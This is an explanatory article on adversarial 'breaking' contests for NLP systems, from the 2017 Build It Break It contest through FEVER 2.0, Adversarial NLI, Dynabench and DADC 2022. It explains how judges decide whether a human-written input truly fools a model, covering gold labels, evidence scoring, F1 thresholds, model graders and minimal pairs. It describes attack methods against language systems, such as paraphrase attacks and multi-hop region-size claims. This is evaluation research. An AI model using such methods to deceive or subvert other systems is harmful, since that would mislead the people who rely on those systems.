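# Judging whether a human-written input is a legitimate break of an NLP system

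## How breaking contests work

In a breaking contest, people write inputs meant to make a natural language processing (NLP) system fail. These systems process human language to do jobs such as sorting reviews, answering questions or checking claims. Researchers usually test them on held-back examples from the same collection that supplied the training data. A system can score well on that test and still fail on wordings that are rare in the collection, and contestants look for those wordings. When a contestant claims a break, someone has to decide whether the system or the contestant made the mistake.

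### Roles and phases

Builders submit systems, and breakers write inputs meant to make them fail. Some contests add fixers, often the original builders, who repair a system after seeing what broke it.

The format came into language research in spring 2017 with a contest called *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*. Its organisers, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, described three phases in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). In the building phase, they released training data, which for the main task was 6,921 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. Three weeks later they released development data, 500 more review sentences without the answers. Builders ran their systems on these and uploaded the predictions.

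The breakers then received the systems' predictions but not the systems themselves, so they had to guess at weaknesses from a list of right and wrong answers. They also received 500 new review sentences. A breaker chose one of these sentences, wrote a slightly altered version of it, and gave the correct answer for both. Two inputs that differ by one small, targeted change are called a minimal pair. Breakers had one week for this, according to the calendar on the contest's web page, *Build It, Break It, The Language Edition*.

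In the last phase the organisers pooled and shuffled the sentences from all the breakers and sent them to the builders, who ran their systems unchanged and uploaded a second set of predictions. The contest page calls this the "Judgment Round", which is a little misleading because nobody judged the sentences. The organisers compared the predictions with the answers the breakers had supplied. They also collected a second set of answers from crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), but only so that teams could look for large discrepancies.

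The contest was small, with four breaker teams attacking six review-sorting systems. The organisers ran three of the systems themselves to increase the number of entries, and there was no fixing phase.

Later contests gave breakers more access to the systems they were attacking. In FEVER 2.0, a 2019 fact-checking contest, builders submitted working copies of their systems, which the organisers hosted online. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, reported that breakers could try out samples of 50 claims twice a day before submitting a final set of up to 1,000. The organisers gave half of each final set to the fixers and kept the other half as a test. Only one team submitted a repaired system.

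Adversarial NLI went further and dropped the separate phases. A crowd worker typed a sentence, saw the model's prediction at once, and kept trying until the model gave the wrong answer or the worker ran out of tries (five in the first round, ten in later rounds). Retraining replaced fixing, since sentences from one round helped train the model that workers faced in the next.

### The tasks

Nearly all the examples in this literature come from four kinds of task. In one of them, sentiment analysis, the system reads a sentence from a film review and decides whether it is positive or negative toward the film. The 2017 contest labelled these answers +1 and -1, and its organisers dropped neutral sentences from the training data.

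In span question answering, the system receives a text and a question and must answer by selecting a stretch of the text. The 2017 version used single sentences. For example, given a sentence about the team UCD becoming Dublin champions by beating St Vincents, the answer to "Who beat someone?" was "UCD". The 2022 contest used short passages.

In fact verification, a system checks a claim against Wikipedia. The standard dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), contains 185,445 short claims. A system must label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for the first two labels it must also find the sentences that justify its answer. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) uses the claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, which is refuted because Wikipedia lists Peter Yates as the director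 and D'Antoni as the producer.

In natural language inference (NLI), the system is given the evidence and doesn't have to search for it. It reads a passage, called the context, and a sentence about it, called the hypothesis. The correct answer is entailment if the context makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the context makes it false, and neutral if the context settles neither. One context in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) described the assassination of a Mexican journalist, Roberto Javier Mora García. A worker wrote the hypothesis that another individual "laid waste to" him. The context entails this on a generous reading of the idiom, but the model answered neutral.

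### Why anyone has to judge

These contests were modelled on a computer security contest in which the judging was largely automatic. Teams wrote programs to a published specification, and other teams submitted test cases meant to expose defects. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes how the contest software decided whether a defect was real. It ran each test on a reference program, "the oracle", and on the program under attack, and accepted the test if it passed on the oracle and failed on the target. In the spring of 2015, breakers submitted 24,796 test cases, and this check rejected 15,314 of them, about three in five, without human review. One full-time organiser ran the event with two part-time helpers.

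The oracle could be wrong, but both sides could appeal to a written specification. Teams earned points for showing that the oracle's behaviour contradicted it, and the organisers ruled on those reports.

No document lays down the right reading of every English sentence, and no program always gives it. If such a program existed, there would be little reason to run the contest. The 2017 organisers defined breaking as "causing systems to make incorrect predictions", so whether an input is a break depends on what counts as incorrect. In practice, a contest adopts some person's answer, called the gold label, as the standard.

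People do not always agree on the correct label. Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 FEVER claims and measured their agreement at 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They considered this encouraging for such a complex task. Their example "Shakira is Canadian" shows some of the difficulty. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, so many readers would call the claim refuted. The FEVER team told annotators to mark it as lacking enough information, because a person can hold two citizenships. Both labels are defensible, but if a breaker submitted the claim marked "refuted", a system that followed the guidelines perfectly would be scored as wrong.

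A claimed break is an input on which the system's output differs from the label the input's writer submitted. A valid break is a claimed break that also passes the contest's rules, so that the fault lies with the system. Over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the models disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of the items. After other people checked the labels, the share of confirmed model errors was 9.52%, so about half of the claimed breaks were not confirmed. The writer was not necessarily wrong in all of those cases, because competent readers disagree about some sentences.

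*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) still relied on human readers to judge whether an edit was fair. People and language models rewrote personal statements with instructions to keep the meaning. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a summary of the original. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites out of 293, and none of the models' rewrites.

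### What a judge has to settle

The 2017 organisers illustrated their rules with a pair of sentences that shows most of the difficulties. The original review sentence is "I love this movie!" and the breaker's variant, also positive, is "I'm mad for this movie!" The organisers expected that a simple system might take "mad" to mean angry and label the variant negative. Suppose a system does this and the breaker claims a break.

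Checking whether the system made an error is easy when there are only two possible answers, as long as the label is correct. It is harder when the answer is a span of text and the system returns a few more or fewer words than the breaker marked, or when a fact-checking system gives the right verdict with the wrong evidence.

The judge also has to consider the two sentences together. Under the 2017 rules, a pair counted as a break only if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, and the edit had to be narrow enough to point to a cause. The edit in the "mad" pair is fairly narrow. The breaker replaced a verb with an idiom, so if the system fails, one word is the likely cause. If the breaker had rewritten half the sentence, the builder would have learned very little from the same wrong answer.

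Breakers must also label the edited sentence correctly. "Mad for" means roughly "love", so the edit doesn't change the correct label. "I'm mad at this movie!" would have reversed it, and a breaker who forgot to change the label would have claimed a break when the system was right. The rules allow both kinds of edit. The organisers also gave a pair in which "horrible" becomes "wonderful". That pair is valid and its new label is clearly correct, but they doubted its value because "even a stupid sentiment analysis system" would probably get it right.

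Whether a person would write or understand a sentence is separate from whether its label is defensible. "I'm mad for this movie!" is grammatical and sounds like something an enthusiast might say, but a reader who doesn't know the idiom could hesitate. Breakers under pressure to fool a machine tend to write sentences that make people hesitate too.

If the builder objects that the sentence is ambiguous, someone must rule on the objection. The 2017 contest had no procedure for this. Ettinger and colleagues reviewed the submissions afterwards and found some of the breakers' labels "questionable". They recommended that future organisers check labels with an outside source, at least where a builder or a rival breaker contests them. Such disputes are more common than one might expect from careful writers, because a mislabelled sentence and a successful attack look the same to the breaker. In both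 cases, the system's answer doesn't match the breaker's label.

Finally, the organisers must decide how many points an accepted break earns, how many a bad submission loses, and whether a breaker who finds that the word "mad" breaks a system may submit it in many different sentences.

### From the security contest to 2022

Ruef and colleagues ran their security contests in 2015 with 116 teams. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) added a later run under the same oracle rule, bringing the total to 156 teams. The language version grew out of a 2016 workshop where Chris Dyer claimed he could construct a failing example for any linguistically naive model, and most of the panel agreed. Three of its four organisers worked at the University of Maryland, as did most of Ruef's group. They presented the results at the 2017 Workshop on Building Linguistically Generalizable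 NLP Systems.

FEVER 2.0 followed in 2019 with the full cycle of building, breaking and fixing. Adversarial NLI circulated from late 2019 and was published in 2020; Nie and colleagues said they modelled it partly on the 2017 contest. In September 2020 Facebook's AI laboratory turned the method into a permanent web platform, Dynabench, where anyone could try to fool current models on several tasks. The sample attack in Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), a glowing restaurant review that begins "The tacos are to die for!", uses the same trick as "mad for". *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the platform's design, in which other people verify the examples that fool a model. The industry consortium MLCommons later took over the platform, by which time users had contributed more than 500,000 examples.

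The 2022 Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC) task ran on Dynabench. Each team had three weeks in May to submit 100 questions about short passages, which an expert then validated under the rules in DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022). A team of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin came first. The team's paper, *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), reports a model error rate of 62% on its questions, but was published before validation was complete.

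In a keynote abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University argued that adversarially collected test sets cannot serve as fixed benchmarks for future models, because they overrepresent the inputs that models of the time get wrong. His objection applies even if every item in the set is a valid break.

The acceptance rules changed a good deal over these seven years, and so did the people who applied them.

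| Contest | An item counts when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security contest, 2015 | the test passes on the reference program and fails on the target | the reference program |
| Language Edition, 2017 | the system gets exactly one sentence of a minimal pair right | nobody before scoring; the breaker's labels stand |
| FEVER 2.0, 2019 | the claim is new, grammatical, correctly labelled and within the guidelines | the organisers |
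| Adversarial NLI, 2020 | the model misses the label and at least two other people confirm it | two crowd workers, with a third to break ties |
| Dynabench, from 2020 | the model gets the example wrong and another person does not | other people on the platform |
| DADC task, 2022 | the question concerns the passage's content, the model fails and a trained person succeeds | an expert validator |

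## When the system's answer counts as wrong

Organisers have to compare the system's output with the gold label before judging whether the input is fair. They usually leave this comparison to software, since a contest can produce thousands of outputs. If the software's rule for comparing answers is poor, it can count a right answer as a break or accept a wrong one.

### Answers outside the label set

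The 2017 sentiment task looks like the easiest case, because it allowed only two answers. Ettinger and colleagues removed the neutral sentences, defined as those scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a sentiment scale from 0 to 1. Some systems still returned "neutral" for some test sentences, which was always wrong because no sentence had that gold label.

A break required exactly one right answer in a pair, so a system that answered "neutral" to both sentences got both wrong and was safe. The breaker team from Ohio State reported in *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) that when systems got both sentences of a pair wrong, the cause was mostly neutral answers from two neural-network systems. These two had some of the lowest scores on the team's sentences, yet they did well when measured by the share of pairs that broke them.

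The organisers' published sample includes two pairs where a neutral answer counted as wrong. Both answers came from a neural network that the organisers ran themselves. In the first pair, a breaker changed "unexpected delight" to "thrill", and both sentences were positive. The network answered positive, then neutral, so the pair was a break. In the second, the gold labels were positive and negative, and the network answered negative, then neutral. Both answers were wrong, so the pair was not a break.

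Making the network choose between the two permitted labels could have changed which pairs counted as breaks. The first pair would no longer have been a break if the network had chosen "positive" for the neutral sentence. The second would have become one if the network had chosen "negative", because it would then have got one sentence right. The organisers could have settled this in advance by rejecting any upload that contained a third label.

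### The right verdict with the wrong evidence

The FEVER contests judged a system's verdict and evidence together with a single measure, the FEVER score. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) defines it as label accuracy, with credit only where the system also supplies at least one complete set of evidence from the gold data. A set is complete if its sentences together fully support or refute the claim. Claims labeled "not enough information" need no evidence.

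One FEVER example is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another gives that county's rank. A system that answers "supported" but returns only the sentence about the riots' location gets no credit under the FEVER score. This rule lowered some systems' scores far more than others'. The 2018 winner had a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%, while the organisers' baseline had 48.84% and 27.45%.

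In the 2019 breaking contest, two types of attack reduced all eight systems' FEVER scores to 0.00. For the paraphrase attack, the team TMLab rewrote Wikipedia sentences using words borrowed from unrelated texts. Nine of these claims passed the organisers' checks, and the systems' label accuracy on them was 43.06%. *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (Kim and Allan, 2019) describes the other attack, which used the sizes of regions. If region A lies inside region B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C. One claim was that the Spanish town of Nerva is larger than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Refuting it takes three sentences of evidence, one of them on the page for the province of Huelva, which the claim doesn't mention. Label accuracy on 38 such claims was 16.12%.

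Thorne and colleagues noted that some systems gave the correct label on these attacks, but never with the correct evidence. The counts here are calculated from the percentages. Eight systems answered nine paraphrase claims, and 31 of the 72 answers had the right label. Judged on labels alone, 41 answers would have been errors, but under the evidence rule all 72 were. The rule mattered much less for the region sizes, where 255 of 304 answers had the wrong label.

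There is a good case for the stricter rule. Random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, so 43% on nine claims is weak evidence of understanding. But the rule wrongly assumes that the gold data list every acceptable sentence.

Thorne and colleagues advised annotators of the FEVER dataset to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. They then had experts annotate 1% of the data with no suggested time limit and all of Wikipedia to search. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of the evidence the experts found. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. If a system answers "supported" and cites only a credit the ordinary annotators missed, it is correct, but the scorer marks it wrong.

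After the 2018 contest, volunteers went through evidence that the systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 valid sets of evidence that the gold data lacked. They also found evidence for 87 claims that the gold data marked as "not enough information", so those labels were wrong. The organisers had picked claims that many systems got wrong, so such errors are probably less common in the whole test set.

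The problem is worse in a breaking contest, because the breakers supply the evidence for their own claims. Before submitting, Kim and Allan tried five claims on seven systems. According to their table, the systems gave the right label in 14 of 35 cases, but only one of those answers came with evidence that was scored as correct. However, they also marked four of the five claims as having many possible pieces of evidence. For example, the claim that more than ten people have walked on the Moon is supported by a list of Apollo astronauts, and also by the page on Harrison Schmitt, the twelfth person to do so. Some of the other 13 answers may have come with valid evidence that nobody had listed.

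*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) dealt with this by inviting 16 of the participating teams to help manually evaluate the evidence that systems had retrieved, partly because adequate evidence for a claim often appears on several web pages. People also need to evaluate the evidence when a break depends on it alone.

### Answers given as spans of text

In span question answering, two people who agree on the answer may mark slightly different words, so contests measure how far the spans overlap, usually with word-overlap F1. Precision is the share of the system's words that also appear in the writer's answer, and recall is the share of the writer's words that the system returned. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

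In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) counted any F1 above 40% as a win for the model, and the 2022 contest inherited this threshold. They set it low so that a model wouldn't lose for answering "New York City" when the writer had marked "New York", which gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 80%.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, who competed in 2022, found that the rule also let real errors through. They asked what the film producer Eric Fellner was working on. In the passage, Fellner told the press that a fellow producer, Tim Bevan, was developing a sequel to "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". (The team published only a paraphrase of its question, which may be why it names Fellner and not Bevan.) The writers marked the sequel as the answer, and the model answered "Tinker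 Tailor Soldier Spy". The calculation goes like this:

- The model's answer has 4 words, and all 4 appear in the writers' answer, so precision is 4/4 = 1.
- The writers' answer, "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", has 7 words, so recall is 4/7 = 0.57.
- F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.57 ÷ 1.57 = 0.73.

So the software counted the model's answer as right, although it named the wrong film. A second question asked when a walkway was open to pedestrians only. The writers' answer was "5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or 9:00 pm during DST". The model's was "5:00 am to 3:30 pm", which are the weekday hours when cyclists may use it too. Four of the model's five words match the writers' answer, which gives an F1 of 0.53, so the software counted this answer as right too.

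The 40% F1 threshold is lenient. A model that returns only a fragment of the correct answer passes it if the fragment contains more than a quarter of the answer's words. Naming the wrong film can also pass, because the titles of a film and its sequel can differ by only three words out of seven, and F1 gives all words equal weight.

This matters most when a question asks for a list. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote a question for the same contest that asked for nine composers, and the model named the first three. Most readers would call that answer wrong. But if the names are about equally long, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.50, which is a win for the model. The DADC Workshop's rules required writers to mark the shortest span that correctly answers the question, so they had to mark all nine names.

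Of the 100 questions Romero Diaz and colleagues wrote, the software rejected 10 on which they thought they had fooled the model. It also wrongly counted 2 as successes because the writers had selected the wrong answer text by mistake. The software's total was therefore 47 successes, and the writers' was 55. The writers had an interest in the higher count, but Romero (2022), in *Task 1 false positives*, had raised the two examples above on the organisers' mailing list, and Max Bartolo, the organiser whose threshold it was, agreed that they looked like valid breaks. Writers could then contest a verdict by putting the word MODELFOOLED in front of their explanation, which left the decision to the expert validator.

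Raising the threshold would catch more of these errors but would also create false breaks. The 2017 organisers ran a small question-answering task alongside the sentiment one, and in training their own system for it, they accepted an answer only if it overlapped with the true answer in at least 75% of characters. If a contest used this threshold, measured against the length of the marked answer, it would rightly reject "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which covers about 68% of the writers' answer, but it would also reject "New York" where the writer had marked "New York City".

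Another option is a separate grade for partial answers. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of how well language models find patterns in tables of data, grades answers as correct, partial or incorrect. It grades incomplete lists as partial and counts only correct answers towards accuracy, so a model that listed three composers out of nine would get no credit. A contest could instead send partial answers to a person.

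### Automatic graders for free text

Most current systems write answers in their own words, so a correct answer may share little text with the reference answers. Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader and show it the question, the reference answers and the system's answer.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often graders misjudge answers. In a pilot, annotators judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect. Exact matching against the reference list rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the incorrect ones. A looser rule, which only required the answer to contain a reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 incorrect ones.

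They then ran a larger test on 998 new answers and had people label 400 of them. The annotators looked up the facts themselves, without seeing the references. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, first for correct answers that lost credit and then for incorrect answers that gained it.

| Grader | Credit lost on correct answers | Credit given to incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
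| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Language model, yes or no, sees the references | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| The authors' grader, which also looks up facts | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All but the last of these graders err mainly by marking correct answers wrong. The language model did so mostly because the reference list was incomplete, the same problem as with FEVER's evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a mathematics benchmark where a standard rule-based checker was right only 66.95% of the time on the easier part, mainly because it rejected equivalent formulas written in a different form.

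Every correct answer marked wrong looks like a break, so this kind of grading error favors the breaker. In the pilot, exact matching flagged 74 answers as errors, and 48 of them (65%) were correct. A model grader does better but still leaves a lot to check. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared one with human raters on legal questions, and they agreed on 88.3% of cases. In nearly all the disagreements, the raters accepted an answer that the grader rejected. About 28% of the answers the grader marked wrong were right according to the raters.

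The same grader becomes less useful to a contest as the systems improve, because a larger share of the claimed breaks are false. If a system answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, the yes-or-no grader in the table rejects about 18 of the 90 correct answers and nearly all of the 10 incorrect ones, so almost two-thirds of the claimed breaks are false. If the system fails on 62 questions out of 100, the rate that Kovatchev and colleagues reported, about 11% are false.

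Other recent work is more favourable to model graders. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared a model grader with fixed rules on mathematics questions with whole-number answers, and the two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 runs. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tested assistants on the EU's AI Act, had a person review 50 of its grader's decisions, and the person agreed with all of them. However, a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

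*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) found that, on 400 short answers, a model grader agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This conflicts less with Feng and colleagues' results than it seems to, because these annotators judged each answer against the dataset's reference. If a reference was incomplete, the annotators and the grader made the same mistake, and their agreement couldn't reveal it.

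Agreement between two graders has the same weakness. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies some answers to expert-level questions and declines to certify others. Two model graders agreed on 184 of 185 answers. Both marked 9 of the 105 certified answers wrong because the answers didn't match the key. On a deliberately generous second reading, all nine were defensible and differed from the key only in convention, interpretation or the way the final answer was extracted. In a contest, a breaker could have claimed all nine as breaks, and a second grader would have confirmed them.

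## The minimal-pair requirement

The 2017 contest asked for pairs of sentences that differed by an edit narrow enough to show why a system got one right and the other wrong. The scores depended only on the right and wrong answers, and nobody checked before scoring whether the edits showed why the system failed.

### One right, one wrong

Ettinger and colleagues published seven of the breakers' pairs with the answers of all six systems, which gives 42 results. Two came from a team at Utrecht University. In one, the team changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain" in a sentence of praise and labelled both versions positive, since a painful film can still be a good one. In the other, the team changed "unnerving" to "hilarious" in a description of a performer's "smoldering, humorless intensity", and the label from negative to positive. The table sorts the 42 results by outcome.

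| Original sentence | Edited sentence | Break? | Results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | 13 | "pain" pair, a neural network trained on phrases |
| right | wrong | yes | 17 | "pain" pair, a deliberately naive baseline |
| wrong | right | yes | 8 | "hilarious" pair, a classifier that counts words and short phrases |
| wrong | wrong | no | 4 | "pain" pair, an older neural network that the organisers ran |

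The organisers picked pairs that broke some systems and not others, so the proportions are not typical of the contest.

In 8 of the 25 breaks, the system failed on the original sentence, which the breaker did not write. The "hilarious" pair shows why these count. Two systems answered "positive" to both sentences and two others answered "negative" to both, so all four missed the same change. If the contest had counted only failures on the breaker's own sentence, the pair would have broken only the two systems that answered "negative". According to the contest's web page, *Build It, Break It*, an error on either sentence was fine.

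Failing on both sentences doesn't count as a break because it shows nothing about the effect of the edit. The network in the last row of the table labelled the unedited "power" sentence negative, so the word "pain" can't explain its second negative answer. The organisers wanted to reward breakers for finding the boundary between what a system can and can't handle, and two failures don't locate it. Under the same rule, systems that answered "neutral" to both sentences weren't counted as broken, which matters for the rankings.

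### The sentence breakers had to leave alone

Breakers had to take one sentence of each pair unaltered from data the organisers supplied. The organisers wanted some control over subject and style so that the systems had a reasonable chance of success. Without this rule, a breaker could have written two strange sentences on any subject and learned only that a system trained on film reviews does badly on something else. Afterwards the organisers considered letting breakers write both sentences within the same subject area, because this might allow more precise edits.

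The question-answering task also required breakers to keep the question unchanged, though they could change the sentence and, if necessary, the answer. The organisers' example of a forbidden edit changes "Terry fed Parker" to "Parker was fed" and keeps the question "Who fed Parker?". Systems must answer with words from the sentence, and the edited sentence no longer mentions Terry. Any system that got the original right would therefore fail on the edit, and the pair would count as a break even if the system understood both sentences perfectly.

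The organisers' example of a permitted edit is less clear-cut than they suggest. They changed "by beating St Vincents" to "when they beat St Vincents" and kept the question "Who beat someone?". They expected a system to answer "they", although the right answer was still "UCD". But "they" refers to UCD, so a lenient reader might accept it.

### How small an edit has to be

In linguistics a minimal pair is two words with different meanings that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat". The contest page used the term more broadly and set no limit on the number of words a breaker could change. Instead, the organisers asked breakers to consider whether they would know what specifically to conclude about the system's grasp of language if it handled one sentence and not the other. They also encouraged breakers to submit a reason with each pair.

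The "hilarious" pair does well on this test. Only one word differs, so a system that gives both sentences the same answer has failed to respond to that word in that sentence. The pair doesn't show why the system failed. It may not have learned the word "hilarious", or "humorless" may have outweighed it.

Some edits were even smaller. Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State took the sentence "Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks" and put quotation marks around "terrific" to make it sarcastic. They submitted two pairs of this kind, and both broke all six systems. But Kyunghyun Cho, who built the naive baseline, reported in the workshop's proceedings, *Workshop on Building Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), that he had removed quotation marks from its training text. That system could not have learned what they do, so its failure may reflect how he prepared the data rather than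 an inability to understand sarcasm. A failure can have several explanations even when the two sentences differ in only one way.

This problem is much worse with larger rewrites. The same team started from "An exceptional science fiction film", put "Many have told me this is" in front of it and added "but I simply can't see why" at the end. Five words became seventeen, and five of the six systems got the new sentence wrong. We can't tell from this pair whether a system failed because it ignored that other people held the opinion, missed the contrast after "but", or did not know that "can't see why" expresses disagreement.

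The Utrecht team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, edited the same sentence by putting "Is this" at the front and a question mark at the end, and reported that many systems missed the negative sentiment. The change from statement to question is more clearly the cause of these failures, but the label is less certain because a reader could take the question as sincere. The Ohio State team's longer ending leaves no doubt that the reviewer disliked the film. Breakers may therefore have to choose between a smaller edit and a more certain label.

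The Ohio State pair about the film *The Break-Up* changed fewer words but has a similar weakness. The original calls the film "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" and describes a miserable 105 minutes with two unpleasant people. The edited version calls it "a grimly compelling horror film" and keeps the rest. The team wanted to test whether systems could recognize that misery suits a horror film, but the edit also removed the insult "excuse for" and added the compliment "compelling". Changing only the genre would have produced "a grim excuse for a horror film", and the review would still have been negative. All but one of the systems got the edited sentence wrong, perhaps because they lacked knowledge of genres, or perhaps because they gave "miserable" and "unpleasant" more weight than "compelling".

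The organisers reviewed the submissions and found that breakers had sometimes changed a sentence significantly, in ways that might not fit what the organisers expected of a minimal pair. They recommended that future contests define minimal pairs more clearly and concretely, and have outside reviewers confirm that each pair is permissible.

A numerical limit might seem the obvious way to make the definition concrete. A team from the University of Melbourne generated its pairs automatically and tried something close to this. Li, Cohn and Baldwin started from the idea of choosing the edited sentence h(x) that minimises

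L(h(x), 1 − l) + α · distance(h(x), x)

Here x is the original sentence, l is its correct label (0 or 1), and L measures how far the system is from giving a particular label. The first term rewards edits that push the system towards the wrong label, the second penalises edits that move far from the original, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this objective directly tended to produce nonsense, so the team trained one program to pick the words to change, with a penalty for each word picked, and then looked for substitutes.

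The penalty kept the number of changed words down but did not guarantee that the cause of a break was clear. One of the team's pairs in the published sample reorders the words of a sentence, and Ettinger and colleagues called its changes too diffuse to tell why systems broke. The Ohio State pair that replaces "a little too willing" with "just willing enough" was much easier to interpret. It broke all six systems, so the organisers concluded that none of them could handle the positive effect of "just … enough" in that context. Counting changed words doesn't distinguish these two cases, so the outside review is probably the more useful of the organisers' two remedies.

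### What the requirement cost

Good pairs were hard to write. The Ohio State team struggled to produce the 100 pairs the organisers had asked for from 521 source sentences, because many of its ideas depended on a particular construction or idiom that few of the sentences contained. It submitted 99 pairs, and according to Mahler and colleagues two other teams, including the winner, submitted only half as many. The Melbourne team ran its program on all 521 sentences and kept 42 pairs, because in the rest the attack was weak or the sentence was poor.

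A few minimal pairs support only weak conclusions about any one kind of wording. If a system gets 80% of such sentences right and its errors are random, it will get exactly one sentence of a pair right 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, whatever the edit. The true figure is probably lower because errors on two nearly identical sentences are usually correlated, but one break is still weak evidence that the edit caused the failure. At the 32% rate, five breaks out of five on the same construction would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Ettinger and colleagues said they would want several pairs aimed at the same phenomenon before being confident.

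Mahler and colleagues did not run significance tests on the differences between systems or between types of edit. They explained that the results were not independent, because all six systems had answered the same items, and that they did not know whether their sentences were a representative sample of hard cases.

### Judging single inputs

FEVER 2.0 and Adversarial NLI did not require pairs. The FEVER 2.0 organisers wanted claims that were not in the original dataset, and several teams wrote claims with no original to compare them with. One team used a template to write claims about the sizes of regions, and another used a language model to write claims from the text of two linked Wikipedia pages.

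Adversarial NLI was meant to be a large benchmark that the best models of the time would fail, and Nie and colleagues collected more than 160,000 training examples. A benchmark item has to be hard and correctly labelled, but nobody needs to know why it is hard. Asking each worker for a second, closely matched sentence would have raised the cost, and the benchmark didn't need one.

Both contests asked the writers for explanations instead. In FEVER 2.0, breakers described how they had made each claim, and in Adversarial NLI, workers wrote why they thought the model had failed. These explanations are guesses. In the example about the murdered journalist, the worker supposed that the model did not recognise the phrase "laid waste". A linguist who later tagged the example listed an idiom, the link between "assassination" and "laid waste", and a presupposition. A minimal pair could have helped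 decide between these possibilities. If the worker had also tried "killed" in place of "laid waste" and the model had answered correctly, the idiom would have been the likely cause.

Scoring single inputs also credits breakers with errors the system would have made anyway. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues applied five automatic attacks to claims from the FEVER dataset and compared the results with a sample of unaltered claims. They scored each set by multiplying the systems' average failure rate by the share of claims that were grammatical and correctly labelled. The unaltered claims scored 43.46%, higher than four of the five attacks, partly because those attacks produced many ungrammatical or mislabelled claims.

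The most successful attack used handwritten rules. One of them turned "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt". The edits kept the original evidence, as Thorne and Vlachos had proposed, so nobody had to find new evidence. Because each edited claim had an original, Thorne and colleagues could compare the two sets. The average failure rate over the six systems was 44.4% on the originals and 63.2% on the edited claims, so about 19 of the 63 percentage points came from the edits.

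The comparison also changes which system looks most vulnerable to the edits. The weakest system failed on 81.7% of the edited claims, but it had already failed on 72.3% of the originals. A stronger system, Enhanced ESIM, failed on 68.5% of the edited claims and only 37.2% of the originals. The rules therefore raised Enhanced ESIM's failure rate by about three times as many percentage points as the weakest system's.

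### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the pair to a small group of inputs. They start from an ordinary test example x and consider all the inputs x′ whose distance from x is less than some limit ε, together with their correct labels y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually chosen so that the correct label differs from the original example's. A system is consistent on the set if it gets every item right, and the published scores include the original example. This is stricter than the 2017 rule because a system no longer benefits from also getting the original wrong.

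The authors did not define the distance d in the formula. They left it to experts to write inputs that were similar to the original but meaningfully different. They also advised against letting the experts see a model's answers while editing, so that the sets would test the task and not the quirks of one model. A contrast set can therefore be fair even if no model fails on it.

The paper introduces sets for ten datasets and reports how a strong model of the time performed on each. The measures differ between datasets (such as accuracy, F1 or exact match), so the scores are not comparable across datasets.

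| Dataset and task | Original test | Contrast set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

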